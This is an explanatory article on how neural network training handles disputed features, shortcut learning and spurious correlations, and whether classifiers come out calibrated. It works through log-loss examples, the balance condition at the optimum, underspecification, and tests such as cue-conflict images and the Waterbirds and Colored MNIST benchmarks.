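# How neural network training handles features on which examples disagree, and whether its predictions come out calibrated

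## Features, disagreement and calibration

A neural network learns to classify pictures from examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, so that its outputs better match those labels. But examples that share a feature often have different labels. For instance, a training set might contain 1,000 pictures with blue sky, 700 labelled "plane" and 300 labelled "bird". Sky is then evidence for a plane, but guessing "plane" from the sky alone would be wrong 30% of the time. This raises two questions: what a network should learn from the sky, and what it does learn.

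People hope for two separate things from training. The first is that the network stops relying on the sky when another feature settles the class. If every bird picture shows feathers and no plane picture does, the trained network should use the feathers. The second is that when only the sky helps, as with a dark speck against blue, the network gives a probability that matches the frequencies, in this case 70% for plane. Either can hold without the other. A network might make no use of the sky and still assign 99% probability to classifications that are right 90% of the time. Another might let the sky affect every prediction and still give accurate probabilities on pictures like those in its training set.

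The counts above are invented, but Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, observed a similar case in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They fed a plain sky-coloured block to a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, at successive points in its training. Early on, the network learned to use the sky, which in their account means predicting each class about as often as it occurs among pictures with sky. Its predictions then swung back and forth, mostly towards plane and away from it, while its internal response to the sky slowly shrank and it came to rely on other features. When they trained a different network in very small steps, the response to features of this kind kept growing instead. A network's response to the sky therefore depends on the training procedure as well as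 on the pictures.

### Basic terms

A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use in its prediction, such as the presence of blue sky. In the example, blue sky is a disputed feature because pictures with it have different labels. Feathers are a distinguishing feature because they separate pictures that have blue sky but different labels.

Features also differ in whether they keep predicting the label in other settings. A core feature keeps the same relation to the label across settings, as feathers do. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Sky is a shortcut, since in photographs from a bird reserve it would mostly accompany birds. Many papers use the term "spurious feature" instead, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the literature treats the two terms as largely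 synonymous. The 700 planes, for which sky gives the right label, are the majority group, and the 300 birds are the minority group.

A feature can distinguish the classes in a dataset without being a core feature. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, imagine a dataset in which pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature and pictures of landbirds do not. The signature separates the classes perfectly but would be useless on another photographer's work. They attribute shortcuts like this one to how people collect data, and contrast them with correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds' tendency to be near water. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious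 one.

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that affect whether a model uses a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature, used alone, gives the right label, which is 70% of the time for the sky. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. A background that fills the frame may well be more available than a few pixels of wing. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed.

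Training itself works on numbers. For two classes, the network computes a raw score called the logit, z, and converts it into a probability of plane:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 0.85 means 70%. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A forecast of 70% for plane has a loss of 0.36 if the picture's label is plane and 1.20 if it is bird.

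Gradient descent reduces the average loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that a very simple model has a single weight, w, which it uses as the logit for every picture with sky. At w = 0 every forecast is 50%, and the average loss is 0.693. For one example, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where y is 1 for a plane and 0 for a bird. Each plane therefore contributes −0.5 and each bird +0.5, and the average is

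(700 × (−0.5) + 300 × 0.5) / 1,000 = −0.2

The step subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a chosen step size, from w. With a step size of 1, w becomes 0.2 and every forecast rises to 55%. The loss on each plane falls to 0.598, the loss on each bird rises to 0.798, and the average falls to 0.658. Further steps move the forecast towards 70%, where the two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel.

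If we add a second weight, for feathers, that also starts at 0, only the 300 birds affect it. Its gradient is 300 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.15, so the same step sets it to −0.15. A bird picture then has a logit of 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the model still predicts plane by a small margin. This first step moves the weight on the disputed feature away from 0 as well as the weight on feathers, even though the presence or absence of feathers is enough to determine every label.

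### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often its predictions are correct. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to each of ten items and gets seven right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. A single prediction cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated, because it is either right or wrong.

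Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort predictions into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues. Here is the calculation for an invented classifier on 1,000 pictures:

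| Confidence bin | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 points | 0.3 |
| 60–70% | 150 | 66% | 60% | 6 points | 0.9 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 80–90% | 250 | 86% | 78% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 300 | 97% | 90% | 7 points | 2.1 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **6.3 points** |

This classifier is overconfident in every bin, but the measure can miss some errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. If 100 predictions at 72% confidence are right 82 times and 100 predictions at 78% are right 68 times, the bin has 75% average confidence, 75% accuracy and no gap. Errors can also cancel between groups of inputs, so some researchers ask for multicalibration, meaning calibration within many overlapping subgroups.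 Lane adds that with more than two classes, evaluators most often check only the class that the model ranks highest, so the probabilities of the other classes may be wrong without affecting the result.

Even perfect calibration is a modest achievement. A forecaster who gives "70% plane" for all 1,000 sky pictures has an ECE of zero and provides no information about which pictures show birds. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) makes the general point with a formula for the mean squared error of a probability forecast:

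error = variance of the labels − sharpness + lack of calibration

Sharpness is the part of the variation in the labels that the forecasts explain. In the sky example, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The constant 70% forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, so its squared error is also 0.21. A second forecaster, who recognises every bird and every plane but gives each answer only 60% confidence, has an ECE of 40 points but a squared error of only 0.16. This forecaster is more accurate, more informative and more cautious than the first, but much worse calibrated. Lower confidence does not by itself ensure calibration either, since a constant forecast of 50% is less confident than one of 70% but misses the true frequency by 20 points.

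A probability also doesn't show why it has the value it does. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats an example in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate from hardly any data. Similarly, the 70% for plane could reflect quite different facts about the 300 pictures labelled bird.

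### Three sources of disagreement

Some of those 300 labels may be wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. For example, a suspension bridge was labelled "pier", and a sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, another snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. CIFAR-10 appears to be much cleaner. Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 human votes for each of its test images, and Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the most common vote contradicts the label in only 0.8% of them. Both figures come from evaluation images and may not hold for training images.

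Other pictures support more than one label. A photograph can show both a plane and a bird, and if the dataset allows only one label per picture, one of them has to be left out. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several classes in a third of the ImageNet images, and report that the original label typically matched the search query that had retrieved the picture. People can also interpret the same input differently without anyone being wrong. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a line of research that treats such disagreement as information, beginning with work on part-of-speech tagging, where the disagreements turned out to be systematic. Ideally, a model would divide its prediction among the plausible labels for an ambiguous picture, but disregard the wrong label on a mislabelled plane. The line between ambiguity and error is not always clear.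 *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists unclear instructions to annotators as a separate source of disagreement, and Volkov and colleagues had to revise their guidelines repeatedly to settle questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

The third possibility is that the labels are right and the pictures are clear, but the model lacks the feature that distinguishes the classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when plotted along one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The standard terms are aleatoric, for uncertainty due to randomness in the relation between input and label, and epistemic, for uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. The division between them depends on which features the input contains, since the overlap in the example looks like randomness until the second feature is added.

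A network can lack a feature because the input does not contain the necessary information or because the network has not yet learned to detect it. If the pictures are too small to show feathers, more pictures of the same size will not help, and only a richer input will. If the feathers are visible, further training may be enough. Rosenfeld and Risteski place a network with random initial weights in the second case, observing that it responds to sky but has no features fine enough to separate birds from planes.

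Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that entirely epistemic uncertainty can remain after any amount of ordinary training data. In his construction, all training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and the label in a second region equals a hidden bit. More examples from the first region give no information about the bit, but a single example from the second would reveal it.

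In the one-weight model above, each bird label moves the weight on sky by the same amount, whether it came from a careless annotator, a picture with two subjects or an obvious sparrow. A model's errors do not show the cause either. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those for which the relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named a class that was present.

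### The idea of shortcut learning

Concern about success for the wrong reason is older than machine learning. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until investigators found that it was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan formulated Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when lower ones are enough to explain it. In a later case, rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were found to be smelling the paint.

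Machine learning researchers had several names for the same problem, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. By the late 2010s they had collected several examples. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them at the beach. A system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

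*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Some rules that fit the training data also work on new examples from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the source changes. Shortcuts are the ones that work until the source changes. Ordinary test sets tend to miss them because test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes.

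They demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues stress that the network could not have inferred from the training data that shape was the intended feature. Position fitted every training label. The sky is a different kind of shortcut, because 300 labelled birds contradict it on every pass through the training set.

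## What the training loss rewards when a feature is disputed

Training lowers a loss, so it helps to know which predictor would have the lowest loss of all, whether or not training ever reaches it. Take the 1,000 pictures with sky, and suppose that a model must give all of them the same probability of plane, p. Its average log loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 examples with a feature are planes and 300 are birds. Forecasting "plane" with a probability of 50% gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693, compared with 0.611 for 70% and 0.765 for 90%. The 90% forecast has a lower loss than the 70% forecast on each plane, but a higher loss on each bird (2.30 versus 1.20). The average loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.7, where its slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero. By the same calculation, the best forecast for any other proportion is also the true frequency.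 *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term "proper" for losses with this property. Squared error is also proper. The number of mistakes is not, because every forecast above 50% gets the same 300 birds wrong and so scores the same as 70%.

If a model could set a separate probability for every combination of features, the argument would apply to each combination. For each one, the best predictor would give the share of planes among pictures with that combination. Most papers call this ideal predictor Bayes-optimal. Real models can't adjust every combination separately, but reaching their lowest loss still constrains their predictions in a definite way.

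### The condition at the optimum

Logistic regression is the simplest case. It computes the logit of picture i as a weighted sum of features,

z_i = b + w_1 x_i1 + w_2 x_i2 + …

where x_ij is the value of feature j in picture i. As in the one-weight model, the loss on a picture changes with its logit at the rate p_i − y_i, and the logit changes with the weight w_j at the rate x_ij. Multiplying the two rates and adding up over all pictures gives the slope of the total loss in w_j. At the lowest point every such slope is zero:

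Σ_i (p_i − y_i) x_ij = 0, for every feature j

For a yes/no feature coded as 1 or 0, the pictures without it drop out of the sum, so the predicted probabilities on the pictures with it must add up to the number of planes among them. On the 1,000 sky pictures they must add up to 700, an average of 70%. The constant b behaves like a feature that is always 1, so the average prediction over the whole training set must also equal the fraction of planes in it. Zinkevich, Davies and Schuurmans show in *Holographic Feature Representations of Deep Networks* that a linear model has the lowest possible loss if and only if its predictions balance in this way for every feature.

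Statisticians have known this for decades. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces it to Nelder and Wedderburn and explains its use in insurance, where it guarantees that a fitted model's prices add up to the observed claims. He stresses that it follows from the fitting procedure and holds however the data arose. The loss must, however, match the function that turns scores into predictions, as log loss matches the logistic function. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) illustrates this with workers' compensation claims averaging about 13,000. A model whose loss matched its function had zero average error on the training claims, for both women and men, while a mismatched model predicted 1,335 too little per claim. On new claims, even the matched model predicted 125 too much per claim.

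Deep networks satisfy a version of the same condition. Zinkevich and colleagues define a network's features as the rates at which its output changes with each weight. They prove that the predictions balance for a feature wherever the slope of the loss with respect to the corresponding weight is zero. For a weight in the last layer, the feature is the activation of the unit that the weight multiplies. If one such unit were 1 for sky pictures and 0 otherwise, the network's predictions on sky pictures would average 70% at the optimum.

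The guarantee covers only averages over features that the model has. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, x, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. Where the ranges overlap, both classes are equally common and the right forecast is 50%. Everywhere else, x determines the class. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The condition above gives a weight of about 1.45, so the model forecasts 79% at x = 0.9, where the true figure is 50%. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

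### Four cases

How the ideal predictor uses the sky depends on what else it can detect. If we add 1,000 pictures without sky to the training set, 300 of planes and 700 of birds, the presence of sky varies between pictures, and planes and birds are equally common overall.

If sky is the only feature, the loss is lowest when the model gives plane a probability of 70% with sky present and 30% with sky absent, which correspond to logits of 0.85 and −0.85. More data in the same proportions would not make the predictions more confident, because the gradients from 7,000 planes and 3,000 birds also cancel at 70%.

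If the model can also detect feathers, which every bird has and no plane has, the sky adds no information and the ideal predictor ignores it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this one of the most canonical cases in the study of spurious correlations. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give the example of naming hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the hair colour in the image determines the label. They point out that a predictor using only such a feature remains ideal where the shortcut relates differently to the label, although ordinary training on finite data often produces a model that uses the shortcut anyway.

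Replace the feathers with a weaker clue, a curved outline that appears in 80% of birds and 20% of planes. Assume that it is independent of sky given the label, meaning that birds have it equally often with and without sky, and so do planes. Among the sky pictures, 240 birds and 140 planes have the outline, so the right forecast is 140/380, or about 37% plane. Another 60 birds and 560 planes lack it, which gives 560/620, or about 90%. The same figures come from multiplying odds. Sky alone gives odds of 7 to 3 for plane. The outline is four times as common in birds, so its presence divides the odds by 4 and its absence multiplies them by 4:

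(7/3) × (1/4) = 0.58, or 37%

(7/3) × 4 = 9.33, or 90%

Since the logit is the logarithm of the odds, multiplying odds means adding logits. Sky adds the same 0.85 to the logit as when it was the only feature. A predictor that used only the outline would predict 20% and 80%, and would be wrong about both groups of sky pictures.

The odds multiply only because of the independence assumption. Suppose the additional feature were instead a bright upper edge, present in exactly the pictures that have sky. Multiplying the odds would count the same evidence twice and give an 84% probability of plane. The condition at the optimum rules this out, because the average predicted probability over sky pictures must be 70%. The two weights must add up to 0.85, but any split between them satisfies the condition.

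The last case is an exclusive-or, in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. For example, a different set of 2,000 pictures might come from two photographers, one of whom signs all of their pictures while the other signs none. The one who signs takes birds in the sky and planes on the ground, and the other takes planes in the sky and birds on the ground, with 500 pictures of each kind. Half of the sky pictures and half of the signed pictures show planes, so neither feature predicts the label on its own, but the two together determine it.

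Logistic regression learns nothing useful from these two features. With all weights at zero it predicts 50% for every picture, which matches the average label for sky, for the signature and for the whole set. The condition therefore holds, so logistic regression can do no better. Adding a third feature, "sky and signature together", would violate the condition, because all 500 pictures with it are birds. A network with a hidden layer can compute this combination, though gradient descent may not find it. Procedures that screen features before training can fail in a similar way. Tuv, Borisov and colleagues (2009) note that methods which score variables individually may miss how useful a variable is when combined with others.

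The table compares the lowest loss that any predictor can reach with and without the sky.

| Other feature available | Planes among sky pictures | Lowest loss without sky | Lowest loss with sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Feathers | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Curved outline | 70% | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Signature | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

Disagreement among the labels of sky pictures is therefore no reason in itself to discard the sky. The labels disagree equally in the top three rows, yet sky is worthless beside feathers and useful beside the outline. They disagree most in the bottom row, where sky is indispensable. The proper test is conditional independence:

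P(plane | sky, other features) = P(plane | other features)

If this holds for every combination of features, a predictor can drop the sky and still reach the same lowest achievable loss. Otherwise, dropping the sky raises that loss by the conditional mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another once the rest are known.

This test concerns only the training distribution, and a feature can pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to the intended task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink would remain informative however well a model analysed the lesion itself, and the predictor with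 the lowest loss would have to use it. The ink would be missing in a clinic where the model examines lesions before any doctor marks them. Better optimisation would not solve this problem, because the training loss rewards using the ink.

### Features that agree on every training example

A different problem occurs when two features never conflict during training. Suppose every plane in a set of 1,000 pictures is in the sky, every bird is on the ground, and feathers again mark the birds perfectly. Each feature is +1 when it indicates a plane and −1 when it indicates a bird, and sky has weight a and feathers have weight c. The logit is a + c for every plane and −(a + c) for every bird. The training loss therefore depends only on a + c, but the logit for a bird in flight, which the training set lacks, is a − c.

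| Weight on sky | Weight on feathers | Training loss | Probability of plane for a bird in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0067 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.7% |

The model with equal weights makes uncertain forecasts when the features conflict, but this does not lower its training loss. The only way to reduce the loss further is to increase the sum of the weights, which makes the forecasts on training pictures even more confident. If the training set also included one labelled picture of a bird in flight, the loss would depend on how the weight is split between the features. The average loss of the model that uses only sky would rise from 0.0067 to 0.0117, while the loss of the model that uses only feathers would not change.

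D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors may behave very differently on data from other distributions. In one of their examples, a simple epidemic model has two unknowns, the transmission rate and the length of the infectious period. Early case counts show only how fast infections are growing, and many pairs of values produce the same growth rate. Two pairs that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure finds depends on where it starts.

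"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports similar behaviour in large networks. Fifty copies of an image classifier were trained on ImageNet, differing only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Two classifiers of eye disease that differed only in their seed also had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth type that was not.

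The problem persists in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model six times, starting from identical weights but with different random seeds. Word error rates on held-out speech from the training source differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from another source, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the training source did worst. The two sources differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't identify which features the runs used differently.

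In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training example, one checking whether a string has equally many opening and closing brackets and the other whether its brackets are properly nested. The test strings had equal counts but bad nesting, so the rules gave opposite answers. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the test strings, most of them fell into clusters that each followed one rule fairly consistently, rather than mixing the two. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the random seed and on settings such as weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

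A few one-layer models judged the test strings by the first bracket alone, although this rule gives the wrong answer for half of the negative training examples. They did not follow the rule on strings like those in training, or their accuracy there would have been much lower. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on strings like those they had seen. If so, even a feature that the training labels contradict can affect predictions again when the input is unfamiliar.

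Training can favor one solution over others with equal loss. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) built collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. All four matched the label during training, but only one did in each test condition. A model with standard training scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit was the informative image and about 50%, or chance, for each of the others. To show that the other images were also usable, they trained eight models together with a penalty for relying on the same features, then fine-tuned them. The best model for each image scored 99.7% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on garments and 67.4% on vehicles. These scores are close to those of models trained directly on each test condition.

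Held-out pictures from the same source share these correlations, so choosing between such models requires knowledge of the task or labelled examples from the new setting. Teney and colleagues note that shape should usually outweigh colour in recognising birds, while the opposite may be sensible for traffic signs. If labelled examples are used, a small number may be enough. In an experiment on detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000. Accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on all the images from those hospitals.

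## How to test which features a model uses

Models with the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures can depend on different features, so a test of feature use has to change the features. To measure reliance on the sky, one would replace the blue behind a bird, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's predicted probability of "plane" changes. In photographs, it is rarely possible to change one feature without changing others, and each family of tests handles this problem differently.

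### Conflicting cues

One approach is to show a model examples in which two features point to different labels and record which label it chooses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small local filters, recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 17% to 43% for three other CNNs.

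Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but might have failed only because the drawings look so unlike photographs. They made the conflict images to try to avoid this problem. The preference for texture depended on the training data. A ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of its answers after training on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class.

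The experiment became the standard test of its kind, and many researchers concluded that CNNs are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images also contained colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had.

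Another problem is the usual score, which divides the number of shape answers by the number of shape and texture answers combined. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that CNNs free to choose any ImageNet label identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the score ignores most of the networks' answers. They then made separate shape and texture images that people could recognise easily, and measured how highly each network ranked the correct label. On these images, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

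A forced choice can mislead even when the images are perfect. Suppose a model adds 2.0 to the logit for plane when it detects sky and subtracts 1.9 when it detects feathers. It would label every image of a flying bird a plane, so its label would follow the sky in 100% of the conflicts, even though it relies on the two features almost equally and gives plane a probability of only 52%.

### Removing one cue at a time

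Burgert and colleagues avoided the forced choice by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid breaks up the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

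| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (a Transformer for images) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
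| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this reliance considerably in the ResNet-50, but EfficientNet remained very sensitive to the finer shuffle. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

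The table's columns are not strictly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Some of the gap between 28% and 80% for the basic ResNet-50 may therefore come from this difference in strength. Comparisons within a column are safer, but shuffling also creates artificial edges, and some training recipes include similar alterations.

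Redundancy is another problem. If a model can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur, removing one does not lower accuracy, even though the model uses both. Burgert and colleagues therefore also suppressed cues in pairs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained.

### Datasets with known shortcuts

Another approach starts with a training set that contains a known shortcut. Researchers divide the test pictures into groups by label and shortcut, and report the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

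*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough waterbirds on land and landbirds on water to measure accuracy on them reliably.

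Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender, since few of the men are blond. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds, but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks scored at least 99.9% in every group on the training pictures, so you could not detect the problem from training accuracy. The result also depends on how long training lasts. After one pass through the Waterbirds training set, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

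In Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test set.

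These datasets differ in whether the shortcut is worth using. A bird's appearance should settle its label in Waterbirds, so a model can ignore the background without losing accuracy. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape gives the right label only 75% of the time. If the two training sets are equally large, colour does so 85% of the time. Shape then gives odds of 3 to 1 and colour odds of 17 to 3. When they disagree, the odds in favour of colour's label are

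(17/3) × (1/3) = 1.89, or 65%

The predictor with the lowest expected training loss would therefore always choose the label that colour indicates, and would score 10% on the test set. A low test score shows that a network uses colour, but it doesn't show that training failed to minimise the loss.

All three datasets are still used, for example in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). But worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons other than the shortcut. Some labels may be wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that language models that accept images may fail on Waterbirds because the pasted pictures look artificial.

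Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a way to check how much of the difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which penalises use of the shortcut. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

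K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model)

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, another common benchmark. The shortcut does not seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++. This may help explain why a remedy can work on one benchmark but not on another. In published results that Bell and colleagues reanalysed, retraining only a network's last layer was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

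### Comparing a model with the ideal classifier

With synthetic data, researchers can calculate how much a model should rely on each feature. Hermann and colleagues generated examples from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other, so its sign indicates the class. The farther the centres are from zero, the more often the sign is right. They then combined the two numbers into a 100-dimensional input for the network.

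After training, Hermann and colleagues tested the network on 900 probe examples that covered a grid of values of z_s and z_c. They measured reliance on the shortcut as

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ_i ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ_i ŷ_i sign(z_c,i)| )

where n is the number of probe examples, and ŷ_i is 1 if the model assigns example i to the positive class and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the sign of the shortcut scores +1, and one that always follows the core feature scores −1. They then subtracted the score of the ideal classifier:

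shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the ideal classifier

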